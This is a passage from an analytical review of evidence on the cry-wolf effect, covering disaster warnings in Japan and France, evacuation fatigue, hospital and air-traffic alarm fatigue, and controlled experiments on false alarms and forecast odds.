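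After a false alarm, the Kyushu respondents tended to feel more pleased and at ease and less sad and angry, much as Lim's respondents had felt relief. The link between perceived FAR and staying at home was weaker among people with positive feelings. The researchers suggest that officials describe a false alarm with the baseball term *suburi*, a practice swing, instead of *karaburi*, a swing and a miss. The idea is sensible, but they did not test it. They also report that people who trust the agency feel better after false alarms, but they label the trust scale in their results from 1 for great trust to 5 for none, which would reverse that finding.

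*Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, a similar survey, instead found that the perceived false alarm ratio had no significant effect on any kind of protective action. It asked 419 residents of Chiba, near Tokyo, about a heavy rain warning during a tropical storm in 2023, and used statistical methods to compare people who were alike except in how often they had thought warnings were false before the storm. A sample of 419 is too small to exclude a modest effect, and a heavy rain warning is not an evacuation order, so both Japanese surveys' findings may be correct.

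Flood deaths also appear to support the cry-wolf effect, but less convincingly than tornado deaths do. Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the Performance of a Flood Early Warning System Affect Casualties*, studied 127 municipalities in four Japanese prefectures after the 2018 floods, which caused more than 700 casualties. Municipalities with a higher FAR had more deaths, more injuries and greater property losses. The regression controlled for the flooded area, the size, age and sex balance of the population, and the rainfall threshold at which the agency issues a warning.

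But the researchers could get figures on the accuracy of warnings only for whole prefectures, and only for the 2018 floods themselves. They gave every municipality in a prefecture the same FAR and assumed that warnings had been about as accurate before the floods. The 127 municipalities therefore have only four different FARs, fewer than the 17 that Trainor and colleagues had for tornadoes, and any other difference between the four prefectures could have produced the result. The kinds of loss do suggest that behaviour played a part. A higher FAR went with larger losses of buildings and belongings, which people can protect with sandbags or move to higher ground, but had no clear link with losses of crops, which can't be moved.

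By contrast, where more floods had come without a warning, deaths were no higher and injuries were somewhat lower. Kotani and colleagues suggest that people who have been through a flood without warning take the next warning more seriously. They cite a survey by Okumura and colleagues (2001), who asked people affected by the 1999 landslides in Hiroshima about hypothetical evacuation advisories. A false alarm lowered people's estimates of their chance of suffering damage after the next advisory, while a correct advisory or a disaster without an advisory raised them. If people learn this way, staying silent to avoid false alarms does not necessarily protect a warner's credibility better than issuing warnings, and it leaves people unwarned when a flood does come.

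A French case shows how easily officials and journalists can blame a disaster on crying wolf. In October 2018, flash floods in the Aude, a department in south-west France, killed 15 people and injured 99. Forecasters had issued an orange alert, the second-highest of four levels, and did not raise it to red until six in the morning, after several towns had flooded. Frédéric de Lanouvelle, a representative of the Interior Ministry, told a television channel that orange alerts were so frequent that people no longer took them into account. But the Aude had had only three earlier orange alerts for rain and floods that year, two in the winter.

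*VigiFlood* (Adam, 2020) describes a game in which players set the alert level themselves. Adam surveyed people before and after they tried a version of it. Before playing, 17.65% said they became less vigilant after what they saw as a false alert, 14.71% said they were never vigilant anyway, and 58.82% said they were always vigilant. She recruited people through her family and professional networks and received 80 answers, but the percentages fit 68 or 34 respondents better, so the group who said they became less vigilant may have been only 12 or 6 people. Many respondents had lived through the 2018 floods, which probably made the sample more vigilant than the public.

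The third orange alert came only days before the disaster, and its rain probably saturated the soil and made the flood worse. People who concluded from the uneventful alert that the next one mattered less were wrong, because a flood had become more likely. In cry-wolf reasoning, each warning is a separate test of the warner, but a false alarm can also be a sign that the danger is building up.

### Tsunami warnings in Japan

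An earthquake across an ocean can send a tsunami to a coast where nobody felt the ground shake. People there have to rely mostly on the official warning, and Japan has issued several such warnings that were followed by small waves.

The strongest evidence that one false alarm can discourage evacuation comes from Katada and Murasawa (2009), *Present Conditions and Issues of Correspondence of Administrations and Inhabitants*, a study of how people responded to the tsunami warning after an earthquake off the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in November 2006. Fewer people evacuated in places that had experienced tsunamis than in places that had not. Katada and Murasawa attributed this to the strength of the shaking and to earlier warnings that no tsunami followed, and they reported that a single false alarm was enough to reduce the evacuation rate markedly.

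This finding matters for governments at the bottom of an escalation ladder because it concerns a first false alarm, which the tornado surveys hardly cover. But it rests on residents' answers to a questionnaire. Kotani and colleagues describe it as a drop in people's intention to evacuate in future, not in the number who left. If they are right, it has the usual weakness that people don't always do what they say they will. People in places with a history of tsunamis may also have known more about which parts of the town were safe, which would lower evacuation there even if they believed warnings as much as before.

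After a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in February 2010, Japan issued its most serious kind of tsunami alert. According to The Japan Times' *Signs of tsunami complacency* (2010), officials ordered some 522,000 people in ten prefectures to evacuate. The waves were between 20 and 120 centimetres high and killed no one in Japan, though they badly damaged fish and shellfish farms. In Scientific American's *Japan Faces Up to Failure of Its Earthquake Preparations*, the disaster-management expert Yoshiaki Kawata said that only 62,000 of the 1.68 million people who received an evacuation warning in the north-east had sought shelter.

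That is 4% of the people in Kawata's figure, or 12% of those under the evacuation orders that The Japan Times counted. The number in shelters may be the only tsunami figure that doesn't rely on people's memory, but it leaves out everyone who went to a relative's house or up a hill. In a survey of a 2025 tsunami evacuation in one Japanese city, only about 40% of evacuees went to an official evacuation site. If the same was true in 2010, about 155,000 people left, which would be 9% of those warned by Kawata's figure or 30% by The Japan Times's count.

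Kanai and Katada (2011), in *Social Correspondences to Urge Residents to Evacuate at Tsunami Arrival*, found from a questionnaire that most evacuees went home once the forecast arrival time had passed, because no wave had come or the first was smaller than forecast. They treated the warning as false while it was still in force, although a tsunami is a series of waves and the first is often not the largest.

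A year later, on 11 March 2011, an earthquake off north-eastern Japan caused one of the deadliest tsunamis in the country's history. For *Interviewing insights regarding the fatalities*, Ando, Ishida and colleagues (2013) interviewed 150 survivors. Many had stayed in dangerous places because the first warning underestimated the wave and because earlier tsunamis had been small. Masataka Ando, who led the study, told Live Science that complacency was one of the hardest problems with very rare disasters. Officials had issued 16 tsunami alerts in the four years before the disaster, and the people he interviewed had seen only small or negligible waves.

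This is plausible, but it is not strong evidence that the 2010 alert or any other slowed evacuation. Survivors explained their decisions after they knew the outcome, and researchers could not interview the people who died. The study also did not compare this coast with one that had received fewer alerts. Some people would have stayed anyway. The earthquake cut the power, so many never received the later warnings of higher waves, and some thought breakwaters would protect them. Even so, more than half of residents left immediately in 2011, a far larger share than Kawata's figures suggest for 2010. The violent shaking they felt probably did more to make them leave than any warning.

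Willingness to evacuate can also fall after an accurate warning. According to CBS News, researchers asked people in Japan about tsunami heights before the 2011 disaster and again a month after it. The share who said they would evacuate for a ten-foot wave nearly halved, to 31%, and only 45% now recognised that a wave of that height was dangerous. The researchers think people judged smaller waves against the enormous ones of 2011, an effect known as anchoring. Anyone who measured evacuation intentions in 2010 and again in spring 2011 might have blamed the drop on the false alarm in between.

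The most recent test came on 30 July 2025, when a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka, in eastern Russia, set off alerts along Japan's Pacific coast. In Shingu, a city about 2,800 kilometres from the earthquake, the authorities issued an advisory at 8:37 a.m., raised it to a warning at 9:40 and ordered an evacuation at 10:51. The wave there was about half a metre high. *Evacuation Behavior in the Absence of Ground Shaking* (Hasegawa and Takabatake, 2026) surveyed residents about three months later and received 283 usable answers.

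Only 18% of respondents had evacuated, with rates of 31% among those who thought they were inside the area at risk of flooding and 11% among those who thought they were outside it. Despite everything that had happened since 2006, official messages had prompted 81% of those who left, and the tsunami warning alone had prompted 52%. Among people who stayed, 54% said they had felt safe where they were, which need not mean they doubted the forecast, and 24% said work had kept them.

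Ohtomo and Kimura, in *Behavioral decision-making processes in tsunami evacuation following the Kamchatka Peninsula earthquake*, surveyed 1,155 adults who had been within four kilometres of the sea in the areas under warning. During the advisory, 23% went to a shelter or elsewhere. During the stronger warning, 17% did, while the share who deliberately stayed put rose from 31% to 41%. Many of those who did nothing at either stage said that it would probably be fine this time. That answer could reflect memories of the harmless waves of 2010, but it could equally reflect optimism unrelated to any past warning, which is how Ohtomo and Kimura interpret it.

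In that survey, raising the alert level did not lead more people to evacuate, whereas in Shingu the warning was the main trigger for evacuation. The difference may come from how the researchers counted, since people who had already left during the advisory had less reason to move during the warning. But the survey's result agrees with Breznitz's observation that people who protect themselves often do so at the first message.

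Neither survey measured how people behaved before the false alarms, so neither can show a decline. Both also provide little information about people who don't fill in online questionnaires, including many of the oldest residents. Research on other emergency messages has similar weaknesses. In *A systematic review of the use of mobile alerting*, Mowbray, Mills and colleagues found only 22 studies of how people respond to phone alerts. Much of the data was poor, and they called for more studies of real events.

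### Evacuation fatigue

Emergency managers and journalists often say that people who have evacuated too many times suffer from "evacuation fatigue". After Hurricane Ike struck Texas in 2008, Live Science's *Why People Ignore Hurricane Evacuation Warnings* (2008) reported that some of those who stayed remembered unnecessary evacuations, while others had nowhere to go and no way to leave. Harvey's *Behavioral Fatigue* (2020) notes many reports that people comply less after several false alarms for hurricanes, wildfires and mudslides, and that people have died as a result.

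Harvey, a psychologist, points out that the phrase covers different things. Evacuating can be so physically and emotionally exhausting that people may not feel able to do it again. Or they may have decided that the danger was less likely than they had thought and that leaving was no longer worthwhile, which is the cry-wolf effect. Expense is a separate problem, because a family that has spent its savings on one evacuation may be neither tired nor doubtful. The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy.

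| Why people stay | What the earlier evacuation changed | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion | Their energy for another evacuation | Time to recover |
| Expense | What they can afford to spend or miss | Money, paid leave, a shelter close to home |
| Disbelief | How likely they think the danger is | A better record, or a clear statement of the odds |

In the earlier example, the family would leave if they thought the chance of a flood was above 5%. If a first evacuation used up their savings, a second might cost them the equivalent of $2,500 in debt and lost work, and they would leave only if the chance was above 12.5%. They still believe the chance is 10%, so they stay. A survey that recorded only whether people had evacuated before and whether they evacuated this time would count them as an example of the cry-wolf effect.

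Exhaustion should be easiest to recognise by its timing. Harvey argues that if it works like muscular fatigue, people should feel tired, recover after a break, and need longer to recover from a longer effort. Two evacuations eight weeks apart should therefore have tired people more than two evacuations years apart, yet hardly anyone in Dow's interviews left for Bertha and then stayed for Fran. However, a hurricane evacuation lasts only days, and people might well tire of one that lasted months, as some volcano evacuations have.

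Inconvenience probably did matter in South Carolina. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and a traffic jam during Bertha led some people to put off leaving until they could see that the storm would land farther north. About 7% of the people Dow's team interviewed stayed because their employer expected them at work, and a few worried that the authorities might not let them back home. These difficulties would have been just as serious if Bertha had hit South Carolina.

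Harvey's main subject was the British government's fear of fatigue during the Covid-19 pandemic. On 9 March 2020, England's Chief Medical Officer, Chris Whitty, argued that restrictions imposed too early would be hard to sustain because people would tire of them. On 13 March, the government's scientific advisers considered the idea that people find quarantine harder the longer it lasts, and their minutes read: "The evidence is not strong but the effect is intuitive." A week after Whitty's remarks, 681 behavioural scientists, including Harvey, asked the government to publish its evidence. The national lockdown began on 23 March. The epidemiologist Neil Ferguson estimated that locking down a week earlier would have saved 20,000 lives, though worry about fatigue was only one cause of the delay.

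Harvey found little of that evidence. In Hong Kong, surveys during the 2009 influenza pandemic showed that people gradually kept less distance from others, but they had also become less worried about infection, and their use of hygiene measures such as masks stayed fairly stable. We might expect people who were simply tired of precautions to drop both distancing and hygiene measures. Among 333 Canadian nurses quarantined during the 2003 SARS outbreak, those with the longest quarantines were more likely to avoid contact with patients the following year, although they may just have lost motivation for their work.

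Harvey also warned against applying evidence from evacuations to quarantine, because quarantine can slow an epidemic, while leaving town does not change a hurricane's path. He expects people who understand this difference to keep complying with quarantine longer. A safeguard that slowed dangerous AI research would be like quarantine in this respect only if the public believed the safeguard was why nothing had happened.

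## Why do clinicians and other trained operators ignore alarms?

Nurses answer alarms late, or not at all, for at least three reasons. They may doubt that anything is wrong, have more alarms than they can check, or be busy with something more urgent. Hospitals call all three alarm fatigue, but only the doubt is clearly a cry-wolf effect, and few studies separate it from the other two. Air traffic controllers seem to keep responding to real alerts even though nearly half of their alerts are false.

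### How many hospital alarms need action

A bedside monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's pulse, breathing, blood pressure or blood oxygen crosses a limit. Manufacturers choose settings that miss very little, so the monitors also sound many needless alarms, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*.

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), one of the largest counts, recorded every alarm from 461 adults in intensive care. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on an American government website about patient safety, puts the total at more than two million alarms in a month from 66 beds, and the rate at 187 per patient per day. Two million alarms is about 1,000 per bed per day, so the two figures must count different things. The lower one probably covers only audible alarms. Outside intensive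 care, children in hospital generate up to 152 alarms each per day, according to *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019).

Few patient monitor alarms need action. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. They called an alarm actionable if it correctly reported the patient's condition and led, or should have led, a clinician to intervene or consult a colleague. By this definition, 12.9% of clinical alarms in intensive care and 1.0% of those on a general ward were actionable.

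Many of the alarms that needed no action were accurate. In intensive care, 75.6% of alarms correctly described the patient's state, so the FAR was 24% if the event is an abnormal reading, but it was 87% if the event is a patient who needs help. Bonafide and colleagues avoided the words "true" and "false" because other researchers use them in different ways. Heart-rate alarms in intensive care were accurate 95% of the time, yet only 1% of them needed action. A nurse can ignore an accurate alarm that needs no action without doubting the monitor.

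### Do needless alarms slow nurses down?

Bonafide and colleagues measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after an alarm that could have signalled a life-threatening problem. They included only alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They also counted how many needless alarms the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: minutes to answer half the alarms | Intensive care: minutes to answer three-quarters | Ward: minutes to answer half | Ward: minutes to answer three-quarters |
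|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more needless alarms as after fewer than 30. The ward results are less regular. After 80 or more needless alarms, the median response was slightly faster than usual, but a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for almost an hour or longer. That group included only 58 alarms. A statistical model estimated that ward response times rose steadily with the number of needless alarms, from 7.7 to 11.5 to 15.6 minutes, although the difference between the two higher groups could have been due to chance.

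The researchers had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was, and they said that alarm fatigue was only one possible explanation. Another is that nurses were learning about a particular patient's alarms. A nurse who has found a loose sensor three times has good reason to think that it has slipped again. Alarm fatigue should also make the nurse slower to respond to other patients, but the researchers counted only alarms from the same patient, so they could not tell the two explanations apart.

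A larger study by the same group weakened the original explanation. Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reported that it covered 38 nurses and 100 children on a ward, and that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable. The median response time, adjusted for other factors, was 10.4 minutes. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reported that nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, and that response times grew by 15% with each hour of a shift. The researchers concluded that long-term exposure to needless alarms might matter more than recent exposure, which they had measured in 2015.

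The 1.2-minute response time suggests that alarms had not become background noise. Nurses were slow to answer most alarms, but they could evidently pick out the ones most likely to mean that a child was dying.

### What researchers mean by alarm fatigue

Most research on alarm fatigue does not measure whether staff respond worse than they used to. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of the electronic alerts that doctors receive, such as warnings that two drugs may interact. Only one review gave explicit criteria for deciding whether fatigue was present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so more alerts meant more fatigue by definition.

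The other reviews reported related figures without connecting them to fatigue. Of the 22 reviews, 12 reported the number of alerts and 10 reported how often clinicians overrode them, but only 3 reported whether the overrides were appropriate. An override rate of 90% would be worrying if most of the alerts mattered, but reassuring if 95% of them were useless.

Ray and colleagues recommend measuring a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences. They say this proposal still needs testing. The method would measure what matters to patients, but a hospital that has had noisy monitors for decades has no baseline from before its staff became fatigued. A fall could also have any of the three causes.

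Research on bedside alarms has similar problems. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (2025), a review of 32 publications, found that definitions varied and that researchers relied mostly on questionnaires and observation. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, 70 German nurses answered 27 questions, and those who worked more than eight days a month had scores similar to those who worked fewer. We might expect a difference if exposure to alarms causes fatigue, but the sample was small and the questionnaire did not measure how quickly nurses responded.

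### Disbelief, overload and more urgent work

The three causes should produce different response patterns. A nurse who doesn't believe alarms would answer them slowly even on a quiet shift. An overloaded nurse would speed up if a colleague took half of her patients. A nurse who puts urgent work first would answer some alarms much faster than others, depending on how serious they sounded and what she was doing.

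Alarms can easily overload a nurse. Suppose she has three monitored patients who each set off 152 alarms a day, for a total of 19 an hour. If she spent two minutes checking each alarm, she would spend 38 minutes of every hour on them. If 1% of the alarms needed action, she would find one that did about every five hours. The review *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* reports that intensive care nurses spend 35% of their working time reacting to alarms.

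Under the cost-loss model, it can be right to ignore an alarm. If there is a 1% chance that an alarm needs action, a nurse should leave her current task only if the delay would do less than a hundredth of the harm that a prompt response to a real emergency would prevent. Helping a patient who is struggling to breathe would come first. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* describes how nurses often face alarms from several patients at once and have to choose between them. Waiting can also be sensible because many alarms stop by themselves. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit lasted 30 seconds or less.

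The best evidence that nurses reason this way comes from *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit*. Observers followed nine nurses and asked them to think aloud as they responded to alarms. The nurses decided, without further assessment, not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room. The most common reason was something reassuring about the situation, such as a medical team already being in the room. Nurses thought the patient needed a clinical intervention in only 7% of the 207 recorded responses.

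However, the observers did not count alarms that a nurse failed to mention, so any alarms that nurses had stopped noticing would be missing from the data. People who know that an observer is listening may also give better reasons than they would otherwise have had. The study shows that nurses can explain many of their decisions to ignore alarms, but it can't show how often they ignore alarms without deciding to.

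Ray and colleagues suggest testing for alert fatigue by comparing override rates across types of alert. Fatigued doctors should override every type at a similar rate, because they no longer read alerts closely. In one study they cite, the rates differed between types. Doctors most often made the wrong decision about drug-interaction alerts, although they overrode some other types more often. Ray and colleagues think the doctors may have underestimated the drug-interaction alerts. If so, the remedy would be to state the danger more clearly. Making the alerts more selective could cause the system to miss dangerous prescriptions.

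Ignoring alarms can kill. PSNet cites a Boston Globe investigation that linked more than 200 deaths over five years to staff failing to heed monitor alarms. It also describes a teenager in hospital who received 38 times the correct dose of an antibiotic, in large part because colleagues had advised the doctor to ignore the alerts. Such advice can pass the cry-wolf effect from one person to another, since a doctor could follow it without ever having experienced a false alarm. But PSNet also notes that few studies have measured how much harm alert fatigue causes, and the death count is not enough to tell whether the staff disbelieved the alarms, were overloaded or were busy with another emergency.

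### What happens when hospitals cut alarms

The most direct test of alarm fatigue would be to remove needless alarms and see whether staff answered the remaining ones faster. Hospitals have often significantly reduced needless alarms by loosening oxygen limits, adjusting monitors to individual patients and training nurses. But according to *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, the reduction was not enough to improve nurses' attitudes to alarms. This casts some doubt on the idea that fewer false alarms quickly restore confidence, although nurses could still dislike alarms while responding to them faster.

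*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before they were given a manual on managing alarms and 46.9% afterwards. An effective response meant checking the alarm, interpreting the signs, and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. The gain may have come from better instructions, so it is not evidence that cutting alarms improves responses. The measure also counts silencing an alarm without investigating it as a failure, even if the nurse was right that nothing was wrong.

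Real emergencies are too rare for a small project to measure how well staff respond to them. The later study of 38 nurses recorded only 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours of video, according to Becker's Hospital Review, or about one every 11 hours. Comparing 50 actionable alarms before a change with 50 after would take about 1,100 hours of video, and a nurse would already be at the bedside for some of them. Counting alarms is far easier, which may be why hospitals know more about how many alarms they have removed than about what staff did afterwards.

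### Compliance and reliance

In experiments, researchers can present many alarms of known accuracy and include enough real events to measure how people respond. They can also measure compliance with an alarm separately from reliance on its silence. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because operators can fully trust the silence of a system that never misses an event.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) tested this with 32 students in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a technical report that became a journal article the next year. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left a safe range. Telling when it had done so took some mental arithmetic. Some students had no help, while others heard a synthesised voice warning when the system detected a failure.

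The gauge failed in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had a perfect warning system. A second group's system detected all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. A third group's system gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the failures. The researchers told the students with imperfect systems which kind of error to expect.

Students whose system gave false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than students whose system missed failures. They also steered worse than students with the perfect system, even while the voice was silent. This suggests that they kept checking the gauge during silence, although their system never missed a failure. False alarms had made them rely less on the system's silence as well as comply less with its alarms.

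This evidence is modest, because each group had only about eight students, and there is another possible explanation. The false-alarm system gave an alarm in 72 of the 80 trials, so students who looked at the gauge early may simply have been getting ahead on a check they would almost certainly have to make. Unlike the villagers in the fable, the students still acted on nearly all the real alarms. They reported a failure after 93% of the true alarms, compared with 96% among students with the perfect system, and accepted only 35% of the false ones. But they checked for themselves, which left less attention for steering.

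Bonafide and colleagues cite a 1995 paper by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton on "probability matching", in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as the share that are true. This is a poor policy if people choose at random which alarms to answer, though it can seem like a reasonable compromise.

Suppose that 27 of every 100 alarms are real, and that an operator loses 1 point for each response and 10 points for each real alarm ignored. Responding to every alarm loses 100 points, and ignoring them all loses 270. Responding to a random 27 catches about 7 real events and misses about 20, for a total loss of about 224. Whatever the numbers, responding at random to the same share of alarms as are real never loses fewer points than the better of the two simple policies. Matching the response rate to the share of real alarms would work well only if people could tell which alarms were real,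 and choosing the right 27 every time would lose only 27 points. Nurses who use the patient's condition to decide which alarms to answer are somewhere between random and perfect selection.

### Controllers who act before the alert

Air traffic controllers receive an alert when the paths of two aircraft may bring them too close together. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) tested for a cry-wolf effect using radar and alert records for 495 alerts. Of these, 45% were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across control centres.

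Air traffic controllers at centres with more false alerts ignored more alerts overall, but there was no evidence that they ignored more true ones or responded more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Centres with more false alerts also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close to each other, according to a conference paper on the research, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009).

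This is probably because controllers can see the traffic for themselves. They judge each case by the radar picture, so alerts that add no new information can often be wrong without doing much damage. The evidence is limited, though, because the data came from only five centres, which gave five false alert rates to compare, even fewer than in the telephone survey about tornadoes. All five rates were also well below the 99% of alarms that needed no action on the children's ward, and controllers might behave differently if nearly every alert were useless.

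### Drivers who ignore a mostly accurate warning

Drivers can also see the danger for themselves, but in one recent study this led them to disregard warnings. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, showed dashcam videos to licensed drivers and asked them to find hazards as quickly as possible. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, and 80% of the videos included a series of beeps. Drivers found the hazard faster with the beeps, even when they came a tenth of a second late. Beeps that came half a second early helped most.

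In the second experiment, half of the videos had no hazard, and the beeps sometimes sounded anyway. The beeps were right 80% of the time for one group and half the time for another. Neither group found hazards faster or more accurately than they did without beeps. Even a FAR of 20%, far lower than that of any tornado warning system, was enough to remove the benefit.

That may overstate the effect of false alarms, because the experiments differed in other ways. In the second, hazards appeared in only half of the videos, and drivers first had to decide whether there was one. They already found 93% of hazards, which left the beeps little room to help. Volunteers may also be more suspicious of a warning in a psychology experiment than of one in a car they have chosen to buy. The second experiment is stronger evidence that drivers gained nothing from an imperfect warning than that false alarms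 caused this.

Song and Wolfe note that in some driving simulator studies, where people heard no more than eight false alarms, compliance did not fall as the false alarm rate rose. Drivers in their own study heard at least 20. Song and Wolfe suggest that people may tolerate a certain number of false alarms before they start to ignore a system. If so, the number of false alarms would matter as well as the rate, but nobody has established what the limit is.

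How drivers respond to an alarm may also depend on why they think it sounded. Driving researchers distinguish false alarms, which seem to have no cause, from unnecessary alarms, which have an understandable cause but turn out not to be needed (e.g. Lees and Lee, 2007, *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*). For example, an alarm is unnecessary if it sounds because the car ahead brakes, but that car then turns off the road. According to Song and Wolfe, unnecessary alarms reduce compliance less than false ones do.

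This seems to conflict with Breznitz's finding that an explanation did not restore credibility after he cancelled a shock. But the driver can see the braking car, whereas Breznitz's volunteers had to trust his explanation. A government that took an unnecessary precaution might therefore keep more of its credibility by showing the public the evidence it had at the time than by saying only that new information had come in.

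### Why public warnings are different

Nurses hear alarms far more often than residents hear tornado warnings. The nurse with three patients and 19 alarms an hour would hear 228 alarms in a twelve-hour shift. A resident who hears five tornado warnings a year would need more than 45 years to hear as many. Habituation and overload could plausibly affect the nurse, but they are unlikely to affect the resident or someone who has heard a single government warning about AI. They could affect staff at an AI company or a regulator who had to review hundreds of automatic alerts a day.

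Operators also usually find out quickly whether an alarm was right. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, had 80 students look for faulty products with the help of an automatic system. Students whose system was more accurate than they were didn't rely on it enough. Telling them after each decision whether they had been right increased their reliance, trust and accuracy, but feedback did not stop other students from using a system that was less accurate than they were.

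A family that evacuates for a hurricane learns within days whether it struck, but may never learn whether the forecast was reasonable. Experiments where people repeatedly make decisions using weather forecasts are closer to the family's situation, although they also usually show the outcome at once. A warning about AI acceleration might have no clear outcome for years, so people would have little chance to correct too much or too little trust.

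Finally, nurses and controllers have a duty to respond. In the 2015 study, intensive care nurses had answered 95% of alarms within about 33 minutes, even after 80 or more needless ones. They responded more slowly, perhaps because they doubted the alarms, but they still responded. A family under an evacuation order can decide not to leave at all, so the same amount of doubt could affect the public more than hospital staff. Duty can also lead a nurse to ignore an alarm she believes is real, because she may have to look after another patient. Some slow responses in hospitals therefore have no equivalent among families deciding whether to evacuate.

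## What do controlled experiments show about cause and size?

Controlled experiments show that false alarms can make people respond less to later warnings, but the effect is modest. In the largest experiment, false alarms made people about five percentage points less likely to buy protection after a warning. None of the other experiments suggests a drop of more than about 14 points. Telling people the odds of the event raised compliance more than cutting false alarms did.

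Field researchers have to compare places that already differ, but experimenters can randomly assign participants to get many or few false alarms, so the groups should differ only by chance at the start. Any difference in response beyond chance must then come from the false alarms or from something else the experimenters changed along with them. The most likely alternative is missed events, which usually increase as false alarms decrease.

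### Salting the roads

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, reported an experiment in which students had to keep a town's roads free of ice. LeClerc (2014) gives the details in his doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*.

The 388 students each played a road maintenance manager for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a forecast of the lowest temperature, and most also saw a computerised decision aid's advice on whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 of play money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they lost $5,000. After each decision, they saw what the temperature had been. Students who finished with at least as much play money as they would have had by following the aid's advice received $3 in real money, plus $1 for each further $5,000 in their balance.

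At these prices, salting is the better choice under the cost-loss model whenever the chance of frost is above 20%. Each student with an aid used one of four versions, which advised salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of frost. Half of these students also saw the chance of frost as a percentage. A control group saw only the forecast temperature.

LeClerc scored compliance by comparing how often students did what the aid advised with how often the average control student made the same choices without advice. A score of 1.00 means the advice made no difference.

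| Aid advised salting at | False alarms | FAR | Missed frosts, out of 18 | Compliance, advice only | Compliance, advice and chance of frost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 68% | 0 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| 20% | 29 | 64% | 2 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 18 | 60% | 6 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| 40% | 8 | 53% | 11 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The top two rows show the cry-wolf effect. Lowering the aid's threshold from 20% to 10% added nine false alarms, and the average score for both kinds of forecast fell from 1.16 to 1.05, a statistically significant drop. False alarms may not be the only reason, because with a threshold of 10% the aid advised salting on 56 of the 60 nights, so its advice gave students very little information.

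The bottom row does not fit the cry-wolf hypothesis. Students whose aid gave the fewest false alarms trusted the forecasts most, but they followed the aid's advice no more closely than the control group did. LeClerc suspects that missed frosts discouraged them. The score for following advice also counts nights when the aid advised against salting, so it mixes compliance with reliance. An aid with a 40% threshold advised against salting on some nights when frost was likely enough to justify it, and students were right to overrule it on those nights. Following its advice every night would have led to an expected cost of $1,138 a night, while students who saw only the advice had an expected cost of $1,042.

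At the other extreme, the cry-wolf effect was harmful because students ignored an aid they should have obeyed. Obeying the aid with the 10% threshold would have cost $963 a night, even with all its false alarms. The students who saw only its advice averaged $1,084, the same as students with no aid.

LeClerc then compared two remedies for students who had only the advice of the 20% aid. Raising the threshold to 30% cut their false alarms from 29 to 18 but did not significantly change compliance, trust or decision quality. Adding the chance of frost raised the compliance score from 1.11 to 1.20 and cut the expected cost from $1,050 to $991 a night. The lowest possible cost was $920, and the control group's was $1,084. Advice alone therefore achieved about a fifth of the possible saving, and adding the chance of frost raised that to more than half.

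This comparison slightly favours the percentages, because the higher threshold removed more than a third of the false alarms but lowered the FAR by only four points. A larger reduction might have had more effect, but it is hard to achieve without missing frosts. The aid with the lowest FAR missed most of them.

### Advice or odds?

Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, compared advice with odds more directly. In each of 100 rounds, students could pay to avoid a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. Protection always cost 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. All of them knew that the loss would happen in half the rounds on average. Some had no other information, while the rest saw a forecast each round that gave the exact chance of a loss, plain advice to pay or take the risk, or both.

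Without a forecast, the best choice is to pay for protection when it costs 25 and to take the risk when it costs 75. Bolton and Katok call this the "status quo" action. They call the opposite choice the "siren" action, which makes sense only if the forecast supports it. The table shows how often players made the better choice.

| What the forecast supported | No forecast | Advice | Chance of loss | Both |
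|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying 75 (siren) | 22% | 62% | 88% | 82% |
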